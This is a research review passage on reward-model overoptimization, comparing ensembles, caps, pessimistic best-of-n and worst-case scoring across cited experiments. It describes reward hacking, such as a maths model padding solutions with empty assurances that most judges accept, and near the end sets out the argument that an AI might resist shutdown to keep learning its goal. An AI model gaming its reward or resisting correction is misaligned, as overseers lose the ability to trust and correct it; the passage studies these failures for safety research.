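The minimum also rejects some good answers. If judges underrate answers as often as they overrate them, at least one of the five will underrate a given answer by more than 10 about 5% of the time. The minimum will then usually reject that answer, however good it is. The median is a compromise. It is off by more than 10 only if at least three of the five judges are off by that much in the same direction. The chance that it overrates an answer by more than 10 is about 1 in 100,000.

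All of this assumes that the judges share no error. If they share an error c, the minimum score still includes all of c, plus the smallest private error. Suppose the shared error exceeds t with probability 0.01·t^(−2), which makes large shared errors a hundred times rarer than one judge's private errors. The minimum of five then overrates an answer by more than 10 about once in 10,000 times instead of once in 10 billion. The exponent is back to 2, and adding judges won't change it. Such rare shared errors are hard to detect from ordinary correlations.

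### Capping the scores

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic result, since no rare answer can then earn an enormous score. The bound has to apply to each answer, because if developers bounded only the average reward, a nearly optimal model could still get that average from rare errors and keep its divergence close to zero.

Capping each judge's score before averaging is an easy improvement. If scores are capped between 0 and 1, one judge's mistake can move the average of five judges' scores by at most 0.2.

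For best-of-n with a single judge, squeezing the scores into a fixed range doesn't change which answer wins if it preserves their order. A hard cap can, because it creates ties. Once several candidates reach the cap, best-of-n picks one of them at random, and drawing more candidates adds no more pressure. Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-n can get worse only if the expected true value falls somewhere as the score rises. A cap below the point where it starts to fall could therefore give lasting protection, provided that answers at the cap are on average at least as good as those just below it. Finding this point requires information about quality beyond the judge's scores.

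Caps can also create errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. With capped rewards, the agent would have no incentive to limit a loss once it passed the cap.

### Errors that depend on the true value

The weakest assumption behind the guarantee for light tails is that errors are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate it. They suspect this is why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models appear to have light tails.

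It isn't enough for the errors to be light-tailed and to average zero at every level of true value. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, the true value follows a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from the middling answers, so the average true value can't keep growing. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

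The outcome is worse if the errors vary most for the worst answers. Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-n can then do worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. An answer whose error has standard deviation σ reaches an extreme score t with probability roughly e^(−t²/2σ²), so at high scores a difference in spread matters more than a difference in true value. In their simulations, one proxy that failed this way still ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly.

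El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak Goodhart's law, under which excessive optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the independence assumption and defined three effects:

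- *Benign*: among the highest scorers, the proxy's correlation with the goal fades to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum.
- *Weak*: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the goal falls to its minimum.

They first studied a goal and an error that are jointly normal. Among answers with proxy scores above a high threshold m, the expected goal is about

m·(Var(goal) + Cov) / (Var(goal) + Var(error) + 2·Cov),

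where Cov is the covariance between the goal and the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes this expression positive, so the effect is benign. The result is less reassuring than it sounds. Joint normality makes the expected goal a straight-line function of the score, so a proxy that is useful at first must remain useful. This rules out the rise and fall seen in experiments.

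In their second example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is low. The goal averages 1 overall and can't go below 0. If the chance of an error above t falls as t^(−a), the expected goal among answers scoring above m falls roughly as m^(−a). Raising the threshold m tenfold divides the expected goal by about 100 when a = 2 and by about 1,000 when a = 3. The lighter tail (a = 3) lowers the expected goal more because, in this example, a very large error then requires an even lower goal. If the heavy-tailed error were independent of the goal, the expected goal would only return to its average of 1.

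### Wrong answers with widely spread scores

Some data suggest that reward models do have the dangerous pattern of more variable scores for bad answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a maths or coding problem and an answer-writing model. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the wider spread. If both sets of scores were normal, best-of-n would improve at first in these cases and eventually choose a wrong answer almost every time. The best wrong answer would catch up with the best correct one at roughly

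n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2·(difference in standard deviations)²) ).

For one reward model on school maths problems, this point comes at about 22 candidates, calculated from the published averages. For another, on harder problems, the two spreads are so similar that the formula gives a number of candidates too large to be feasible.

The 71% figure probably overstates the danger. Many of the score distributions have a long tail on the low side, so part of the wider spread comes from wrong answers that score too low to be selected. Overall accuracy was also still rising at 8,192 candidates. With one reward model, it had risen to 39%, from 33% at 32 candidates. But in the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 16% to 5%.

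Gui and colleagues found few failures in smaller tests. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, the only failures were in code generation. With 256 answers per maths problem, none of four reward models showed a clear downturn when given the question as well as the answer. When one of them was given only the answer, its accuracy peaked at four answers per problem and then fell by 6 percentage points.

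Averaging several judges would delay this kind of failure but not prevent it, because the wrong answers would still have the wider spread. If the judges' errors are independent, averaging J of them divides both standard deviations by √J, which raises the crossing point to the power J. Five independent judges would move it from 22 candidates to about 5 million. A panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, like Kohli's, would move it to about 900.

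## Experiments on how far ensembles and pessimism move the turning point

In theory, an ensemble moves the turning point a long way if its members make mostly different errors, and much less if they share them. Researchers test this by optimizing a language model against an ensemble and measuring the quality of its answers separately. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that cautious ensembles practically eliminated the downturn, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found faults in *Helping or Herding?* that no ensemble prevented.

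### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose that k reward models give an answer the scores r₁ to r_k. The three common rules are:

- *Mean*: (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- *Minimum*: the lowest of r₁ to r_k
- *Mean minus spread*: the mean minus w times the spread of the scores

Coste and colleagues measured the spread by the variance, while Eisenstein and colleagues used the standard deviation. With the variance, the right value of w depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

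If four judges give an answer 3 points and a fifth gives it −1, the fifth judge lowers the mean from 3 to 2.2 but lowers the minimum all the way to −1. The variance is 2.56, so with w at 0.5 the third rule gives 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.56 = 0.92. None of the rules corrects an error that all the judges share, because it raises every score equally and leaves the spread unchanged.

Taking the minimum score across an ensemble can also go wrong because each model's scores have an arbitrary offset. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to all its scores for that prompt changes none of its predictions. These offsets don't affect which answer has the highest mean, but the minimum may just follow whichever model happens to score lowest overall. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a training term that pulls the two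 scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

### What the rules assume about uncertainty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula. They treat the judges' scores as a probability distribution over the answer's true reward. They then imagine an adversary who can replace this distribution with a worse one, but who pays λ for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The answer's score is the lowest total of average reward and payment that the adversary can reach:

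score = −λ·log(average of e^(−r/λ)).

If λ is very large, the adversary can't change anything, and the formula gives the mean. As λ approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, it gives exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ, which is the third rule with w = 1/(2λ). Hahami and colleagues suggest using the strength of the KL penalty in training as λ, so that developers don't have to tune w separately.

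For the five judges above, the formula and the variance rule compare as follows:

| λ | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |

In the last row, the variance rule scores the answer lower than the harshest judge did. Hahami and colleagues point out this fault, which arises because the scores of four satisfied judges and one dissenter don't look normally distributed. It appears when λ is small, which is also when the KL penalty is weak and optimization is strong. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five judges and normally distributed scores.

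Uncertainty alone doesn't justify pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version of the formula, with no adversary, in which uncertainty raises the score. If the judges' scores were a fair sample of what the true reward might be, their plain mean would estimate the expected true reward, and the result from Aouad and colleagues suggests that optimizing this expectation is safe. The argument for pessimism is that the scores are not a fair sample, and that a search will find the answers whose scores are most misleading. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

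### Five reward models and a synthetic gold score

Coste and colleagues adapted the set-up of Gao and colleagues to openly available models. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They reversed 25% of the resulting labels at random, because human raters often disagree in about that share of cases, and trained five proxy reward models on the labels. The proxies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting values of their output layer and the order of their training data. In the main experiments, the proxies had 44 million parameters and the language model they scored had 1.4 billion.

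The researchers first used best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, or about 8.4 nats. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when they used the ensemble's mean, but not when they used the minimum or the variance penalty. All the ensembles ended with gold scores higher than the average for single reward models, by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% without noise. If the minimum and the variance penalty have a turning point in this set-up, it lies beyond 12,500 candidates.

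In reinforcement learning, a harder test, the gold score still declined under both cautious rules when there was no KL penalty, though less than with a single reward model. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to the cautious rules stopped the decline with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty of 0.2 and lowered quality considerably. The optimizer therefore still had to be limited when an ensemble was used, but a penalty one-twentieth as large was enough.

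Coste and colleagues also extended training with the small penalty from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. The gold score stayed near its peak, and they suggested that it would stay there however long training continued. That goes further than the experiment supports, because a fixed penalty limits how good the model can get, and extra steps add little optimization pressure once training is close to that limit. Weakening the penalty would be a better test of strong optimization, and the gold score did decline in the runs without a penalty.

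The judges' disagreement helps explain why pessimism worked. With noisy labels, training the language model against the judges' mean score raised the variance of the five scores to about 2.5 times its starting level. With a variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%. The language model had evidently been exploiting errors that the judges did not share, which a variance penalty can detect. Adding a fourth judge helped noticeably, but a fifth added little.

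The sample answers show that a rising gold score doesn't mean the answers are true. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the model trained against a single proxy kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The two models trained with the cautious rules gave more varied answers, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown. These errors aren't surprising, because a model of this size contains few facts.

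### Human labels and faults that every judge shared

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human labels. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were to summarize Reddit posts, to reply as a helpful assistant, and to summarize news articles without factual errors.

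The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, and on the Reddit task their accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point at every size. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on both the Reddit and assistant tasks. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often and tended to overrate each other's choices. This matters for Coste's ensembles, whose members all came from the same pretrained model.

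A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same data, judged the results. For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n, the 3-billion-parameter models beat the starting model at these rates:

| Scored by | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum did worst overall. In their audit of maths panels, Afrin and Shihab likewise found no rule that clearly beat the mean.

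Best-of-n used at most 64 candidates here, too few to reveal much about a turning point. Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further. The larger T5 judge's scores often fell for single reward models and for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining seed. For ensembles with different pretraining seeds, they fell only when the members were the smallest models. But there was more reward hacking when measured with a second judge, PaLM-2, which had not been trained on the same preference data. The T5 judge probably shared some of the reward models' errors, so its scores understated the decline.

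The researchers then looked at the answers themselves and found five faults that the ensembles didn't prevent:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the figure was roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied much longer stretches of the original post.
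- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries gave fewer numbers, which makes a factual error less likely but also makes the summary less useful.

The lists are the most telling case because the preference data show no preference for them, so the reward models didn't simply learn a bias from the raters. The models seem to have extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the answers no longer resembled the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles often estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it far from familiar examples, where optimization tends to lead.

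### Why the two papers reached different conclusions

The results conflict less than the papers' tone suggests. Both groups found that ensembles beat single reward models and saw declines under reinforcement learning when the KL penalty was weak or absent. Coste and colleagues emphasized that a small penalty removed the decline they could measure, while Eisenstein and colleagues emphasized the reward hacking that remained.

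The source of the errors explains much of the rest. Coste et al. added noise by reversing labels at random, which favours no particular style of answer. Different reward models are likely to fit such noise differently, and an ensemble can remove errors of this kind. The gold model also supplied the labels, so apart from the noise they matched the goal exactly, which human labels are not guaranteed to do.

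The groups also increased optimization pressure differently. Coste and colleagues followed the gold score during one training run. Eisenstein and colleagues used a more demanding method, training a separate model close to convergence for each penalty strength. They argued that a model measured partway through training may not yet have exploited the proxy as fully as its KL divergence allows.

Neither paper shows that an ensemble gives lasting protection. Coste's experiments are good evidence that an ensemble can delay the turning point for a long time when its members mostly don't share errors. Eisenstein's are good evidence that training on human labels leaves shared errors that reinforcement learning can exploit, even with five separately pretrained judges.

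### Newer ways to build an ensemble

Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computation ensembles need or make their scores more conservative. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate reward models with one network with three output layers, which also reduced the decline in a gold score. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained several specialized components inside one reward model and then merged them into a single network. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model and a small KL penalty, two of their three versions generally had higher gold scores than ensembles using the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. The gold score still peaked and then fell, but it ended well above the score for an ordinary reward model.

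Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used disagreement among ten reward models to decide how far the language model could move on each answer. In a simulated choice among three options, this cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting point from 39% to 0.15%. They then trained 80 small language models with the method and 80 without it, and those trained with it gave more consistent results. The method is useful protection against a reward model that happens to be inaccurate, but the experiments don't locate a turning point.

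Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained several language models on separate parts of the preference data. They gave each answer the lowest probability that any of the models assigned it, then rescaled the probabilities. In one of the larger tests, with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, the method improved on ordinary preference training. Its guarantee covers a simplified setting with finite lists of prompts and answers, and it assumes that people's choices depend on the true reward plus random noise. A bias shared by all the raters would violate that assumption, and dividing the data among the models wouldn't remove the bias.

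### Four judges and a late collapse

The clearest failure of a panel comes from a task with known answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on the GSM8K school maths problems, using the answer key only to measure true accuracy. They gave a judge each solution and asked it "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability of replying "Yes".

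With the model acting as its own judge, accuracy at first rose from roughly 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in training with the answer key. When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions were filled with empty assurances that the answer must be correct, or repeated the final answer many times.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had found stock phrases that most of the judges accepted.

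Averaging logarithms is already a cautious rule, which makes this stronger evidence against panels. Suppose three judges assign "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns it 1%. The ordinary average is about 75%, but averaging the logarithms gives the same reward as if all four had assigned it 31%. A single firm objection should therefore have lowered the reward sharply. However, the panel was small, one of its members was the model in training, and the loss function had no KL penalty.

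Giving a single judge the correct answers to a small share of the problems helped far more than adding judges. When the judge's instructions included the answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This fits Afrin and Shihab's argument that detecting shared error requires an anchor, which the correct answers provided here. It is encouraging that so few answers were enough, but answers in school maths are unusually clear, and we don't know whether occasional expert verdicts on essays or advice would work as well.

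### Pessimistic best-of-n

The word "pessimism" can also refer to caution about rare answers, which requires only one reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, begin with a general limit on the damage that best-of-n can do. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers, calculated as a root mean square:

1. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as probable as before.
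2. The mean squared error on the chosen answer is therefore at most n·ε².
3. The average error on the chosen answer is therefore at most ε·√n.

If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the limit is 0.1 with four candidates and 0.5 with a hundred. Afrin and Shihab's limit grows much more slowly, but it assumes that very large errors are rare. Without that assumption, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss in the worst case does grow about as fast as √n.

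Their alternative to best-of-n works roughly like this:

1. Draw many answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff at which the average excess over it equals a chosen number β. Scores below the cutoff count as zero excess.
3. Pick an answer at random, with probability proportional to its excess.

Suppose 999 of 1,000 answers score 0.5 and one scores 1 by mistake. Best-of-n always picks the mistake. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.4, so the mistake exceeds it by 0.6 and each of the others by 0.1. The method therefore picks the mistake about 0.6% of the time.

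No answer can become more than about 1/β times as probable as it was before, however many candidates there are. Past a certain number, extra candidates add almost no optimization pressure. The method limits the optimizer, and it works whether an error is private or shared.

The guarantee sets a lower bound on true performance. As the number of candidates grows, performance can still fall towards that bound, but not below it. The bound depends on β because one term in the possible loss is proportional to ε²/β, so a developer who keeps lowering β to get higher scores can bring the problem back. Raising β makes the method pass over more of the best answers. The ideal value depends on the size of the reward model's error, which a developer may not know.

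Huang and colleagues tested the method on school maths, harder maths and science questions, using true accuracy as the measure. They compared it with best-of-n at 8,192 candidates. These are the gains in accuracy on GSM8K for one language model, Phi-3-Mini, relative to its accuracy without any selection:

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | 0.9% |
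| 2 billion | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| 3 billion | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| 7 billion | 13.1% | 12.4% |

The method helped most with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. The comparison also favours the method, because the researchers reported results for the best value of β but didn't choose the best number of candidates for best-of-n. The method's main advantage is that performance barely declined as the number of candidates grew, so developers don't have to guess when to stop adding them.

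### Whether early caution can backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that caution at one stage of training can make reward hacking worse at the next. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on preference data at three levels of caution, where more caution meant staying closer to the original model. They then trained each version further against the mean of three reward models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of total damage rose with caution, from 31 to 43 to 146.

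This is weak evidence. There were only three levels of caution, and the most cautious version also had a stronger penalty in the second stage, so we can't separate the two effects. The damage measure is a bigger problem. It divides each score by its starting value and then subtracts the true score from the proxy score. For the least cautious version, the difference reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula would then divide by about one ten-millionth, and a later accuracy of only 36% would produce the figure. The negative sign would also mean that true accuracy had improved, but the damage measure ignores negative differences.

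Sahoo and colleagues' proposed explanation doesn't fit the data either. They suggest that caution makes a model's answers less varied and less like the reward models' training data. But the three versions had almost the same variety at the start of the second stage, and the most cautious one gave answers closer to the training data. The paper's proof also implies that variety should increase with caution. Caution in one stage may still cause trouble in the next, but a convincing test would need more runs and a sounder measure of damage.

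### Small models and imperfect gold scores

Most of the reward models in these experiments had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the language models had 7 billion or fewer. Larger reward models make fewer errors, which should delay the downturn, but larger language models may be better at finding the errors that remain, perhaps even on purpose. The turning point for the most capable systems could therefore come earlier or later than it did in these experiments.

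The choice of gold score probably makes ensembles look better than they are. Scores from Coste's gold model, which had labeled the proxies' training data, did not decline once there was a small KL penalty. Eisenstein's first judge was trained on the same data as the proxies and showed some decline, while their more independent judge showed more. Rentschler and Roberts used an answer key and found a collapse. These experiments differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if gold scores share some of the proxies' errors. Answer keys avoid this problem, but they cover only tasks with clear answers and usually don't measure the quality of the reasoning.

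The table compares the main experiments. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

| Remedy | Setup | Shift of the turning point | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum or variance penalty (Coste and colleagues) | Best-of-n, five small reward models, synthetic gold score | Beyond 12,500 candidates, if there is one | Errors that the gold model misses |
| The same rules (Coste and colleagues) | RL, same models and gold score | Smaller decline without a KL penalty, no decline seen with a small one | Still needs a limit on the optimizer |
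| Five separately pretrained reward models (Eisenstein and colleagues) | RL, human labels, two model judges | Decline less common, but still present | Lists, long summaries, copying, missing numbers |
| Merged reward model (Fu and Xue) | RL, 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, gold model of 13 billion | Higher peak and smaller decline | Gold score still falls after its peak |
| Average of four judges (Rentschler and Roberts) | RL, school maths, answer key as gold score | Late collapse remains | Stock phrases that most judges accept |
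| One judge with 1% of the answers (Rentschler and Roberts) | Same task and gold score | Collapse largely prevented during the run | Slight decline, and needs known answers |
| Pessimistic best-of-n (Huang and colleagues) | Up to 8,192 candidates, answer keys as gold score | Little or no decline as candidates increase | Loss can return if β is too small |
| Cautious early training (Sahoo and colleagues) | RL against three reward models, school maths | Unclear | Unreliable measure of damage |

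## Worst-case scoring when the true goal is missing from the set

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble is a special case of a more general rule. Start with a *proxy set*, a collection of goals that might be the true one. Then choose the policy (a plan for how a system acts in every situation) whose lowest expected score over the set is highest. If J_i(π) is the expected score of policy π under goal i, the rule picks the π that maximizes

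min over i of J_i(π).

The set may contain five reward models or infinitely many possible goals. Unlike averaging, worst-case scoring offers a guarantee that holds however hard a system optimizes, provided the true goal is in the set.

### The guarantee and what weakens it

Let π* be the chosen policy and m its lowest score over the set.

1. Every member of the set gives π* a score of at least m.
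2. If the true goal is a member, the true value of π* is therefore at least m.

The proof does not limit how strong the optimizer can be. Stronger optimization can only raise m, which raises the lower bound on the true value, although the true value can still fall towards that bound.

If the true goal is missing, part of the guarantee may survive. Take any mixture of the members, meaning a weighted average of their scores with weights that add up to one. An average can't be lower than its lowest part, so every mixture also gives π* at least m. Therefore

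true value of π* ≥ m − (mixture's score for π* − true value of π*).

The expression in brackets is the amount by which the mixture overrates π*. If the nearest mixture overrates it by ε, the floor drops from m to m − ε. If the true goal is a mixture of members, the floor stays at m. For example, if one member counts only speed and another only safety, the set covers every weighted average of the two.

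The relevant distance is the one measured on the outcomes that π* produces. A mixture may match the true goal almost perfectly on the training data and still be far from it on those outcomes, because a strong optimizer can produce outcomes very unlike the training data.

### An example with four attributes

Suppose a system divides a budget of 10 among four attributes, and the true value is the sum of their natural logarithms, so an even split is best. The set contains three proxies, all of which omit the fourth attribute. Each proxy gives a weight of 2 to the logarithm of a different one of the first three attributes and 0.5 to the logarithms of the other two.

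The rule handles the disagreement sensibly by treating the first three attributes equally. If each of them gets x, every proxy gives a score of 3·log x. The only way to raise the worst-case score further is to take from the fourth attribute.

| Fourth attribute | Each of the others | Worst-case score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.58 | 1.28 |
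| 0.01 | 3.33 | 3.61 | −1.00 |
| 0.001 | 3.333 | 3.61 | −3.30 |

Beyond 0.01, the worst-case score can rise by at most 0.003 more, while the true value falls without limit. The three proxies give identical scores in every row, so comparing them gives no warning of the fall.

An equal mixture of the three proxies matches the true goal except that it omits the logarithm of the fourth attribute. When that attribute is 0.01, the mixture overrates the outcome by 4.6, the difference between 3.61 and −1.00. If the attribute had stayed between 0.8 and 1.25 in the training data, the error in that data would have been at most 0.22.

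Adding the true goal to the set fixes the problem, though not perfectly. The rule then gives the fourth attribute 1 and the others 3 each, for a true value of 3.30, when 3.67 is possible. Adding a goal that gives the fourth attribute only a tenth of its true weight also helps. The rule then lowers that attribute to 0.32 and the true value to 2.38, but no further.

### How general the failure is

The example's logarithms make the failure dramatic, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that it is much more general. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and a robot optimizes a proxy that covers only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. While an unlisted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can always lower it a little and spend the freed resources on a listed one. Under two conditions,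 this eventually makes the person as badly off as you like, whichever attributes the proxy lists and however the robot optimizes:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute becomes less valuable relative to its cost as it grows, and the attributes contribute separately to value and cost.
- At least one unlisted attribute can fall far enough.

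The theorem also covers worst-case scoring, because the minimum of several proxies that omit the same attribute is also a proxy that omits it. Adding more such proxies to the set therefore doesn't help.

The second condition determines how bad the result can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content, where people value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. An even split gives a total of 20, while maximizing only revenue plus engagement gives about 14. The loss is limited because making diversity or well-being negative would use up resources in this example.

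We might also want a stronger property than a floor: a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy with this property *unhackable*. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because each extra point from the proxy is also a point of true value, and skipping the kitchen loses only one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

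Even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.5, while cleaning the kitchen every time scores 0 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If a system can freely adjust its action probabilities, even within a small range, an unhackable proxy must rank all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant, which makes the proxy useless. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Unless two linear functions rise in exactly the same direction, some change raises one and lowers the other. The problem remains even among policies that score nearly as well as possible.

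Taking the minimum score doesn't avoid the theorem either. If the rule takes the lowest score for each outcome separately, the result is just another reward function. If it compares whole policies, one reward function in the set usually gives the lowest score throughout a small range of policies, and the theorem applies to that function within that range.

But a hackable proxy can still be safe enough to use. In the four-attribute example with the true goal in the set, moving from the even split to the rule's choice raises the worst-case score from 2.75 to 3.30 and lowers the true value from 3.67 to 3.30. This counts as hacking, but the true value still doesn't fall below the worst-case score. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since it also counts policies that no realistic search would find. Aouad and colleagues' safe proxy protects the true reward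 only on average across the possible true rewards, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

### Inferring the set from what a designer wrote

How could a system come to consider a goal that its designer forgot to mention? Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating the written goal as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpreting it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer with true goal w writes proxy p with a probability proportional to

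exp(β × expected true reward, under w, of the behaviour that p produces in training),

where a larger β means a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true goal. If the training situations couldn't reveal the difference between two goals, both remain plausible.

The researchers tested this in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer doesn't anticipate lava, which is absent from the training map but covers 5% of the test map. Goals that include a penalty for lava therefore fit the proxy as well as goals that don't. The robot samples plausible goals and plans for the worst one, so it goes around the lava, while a robot that follows the proxy literally may drive through it.

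The method worked reliably when the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 numerical readings per square and no lava detector. It still usually avoided lava when the proxy used the raw readings. It did worse when a classifier had already labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no label for lava and could mistake it for a target.

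Inverse reward design can restore an attribute the designer forgot if the robot's inputs reveal it and one of the goals the robot considers gives that attribute roughly the right weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method would probably fail if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, because no weighted sum of the three would match the true reward. They also point out that a robot this cautious would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava.

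### When learning removes the caution

Uncertainty about the goal might also make an AI system willing to let people correct it or switch it off. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, argues that the system could lose this willingness as it learns.

In its example, an AI thinks three goals are equally likely and that people know the right one. It starts to pursue the first goal, and people move towards the off switch. The AI concludes that the first goal is wrong and the other two are equally likely. Suppose a compromise between them would achieve 40% of what is possible under either goal, while people left to themselves would achieve 70% under the right one. Letting people switch it off is then better than compromising. But the AI could also avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue it. If this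 would achieve 95%, an AI that foresees this option has a reason to resist from the start.

This might do little harm if the AI eventually learned the true goal. Let T be the goal it would pursue after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably obtain. If it were still uncertain at that point, it would give fixed weights to the remaining goals, so T would still act as a single fixed goal. If T is far from what people want, the AI has the same reasons to resist correction as an AI that had T as its goal from the start.

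*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes itself as a reply by MIRI, an AI safety organization, to Stuart Russell's research group CHAI. It imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Every goal in the AI's set of possible goals involves filling the universe with paperclips, so learning about colours will not correct this mistake.

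Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that an AI whose learning leads to the right goal doesn't need to defer. The main question is therefore whether anyone can specify a starting set and a learning rule that end up close enough to the true goal. According to Arbital, as of 2017 critics had immediately refuted every formal proposal of this kind.

The AI that Arbital describes maximizes an average over possible goals. An AI that used worst-case scoring and never removed a goal from its set would stay cautious, but it would also keep guarding against low scores on goals that the evidence had ruled out.

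### Widening the set

Adding goals to the set to make sure it includes the true one will, if taken far enough, make doing nothing the best policy. Suppose that the set contains the opposite of every goal in it, and that each policy's score is its improvement over doing nothing. A policy that does better on one goal does worse on its opposite, so no policy can have a worst-case score above zero, which is what doing nothing scores.

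This can happen even if the set contains no exact opposites. A useful plan normally uses electricity, makes noise or takes up somebody's time. If one goal in the set is only to save electricity, another only to avoid noise and another only to save people's time, almost any plan will score badly on at least one of them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reached a similar result by considering every way a robot might raise its proxy score. In the worst case, it gains a tiny amount of a listed attribute while destroying a huge amount of an unlisted one. Switching the robot off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome, which they call "unsatisfying and unsurprising".

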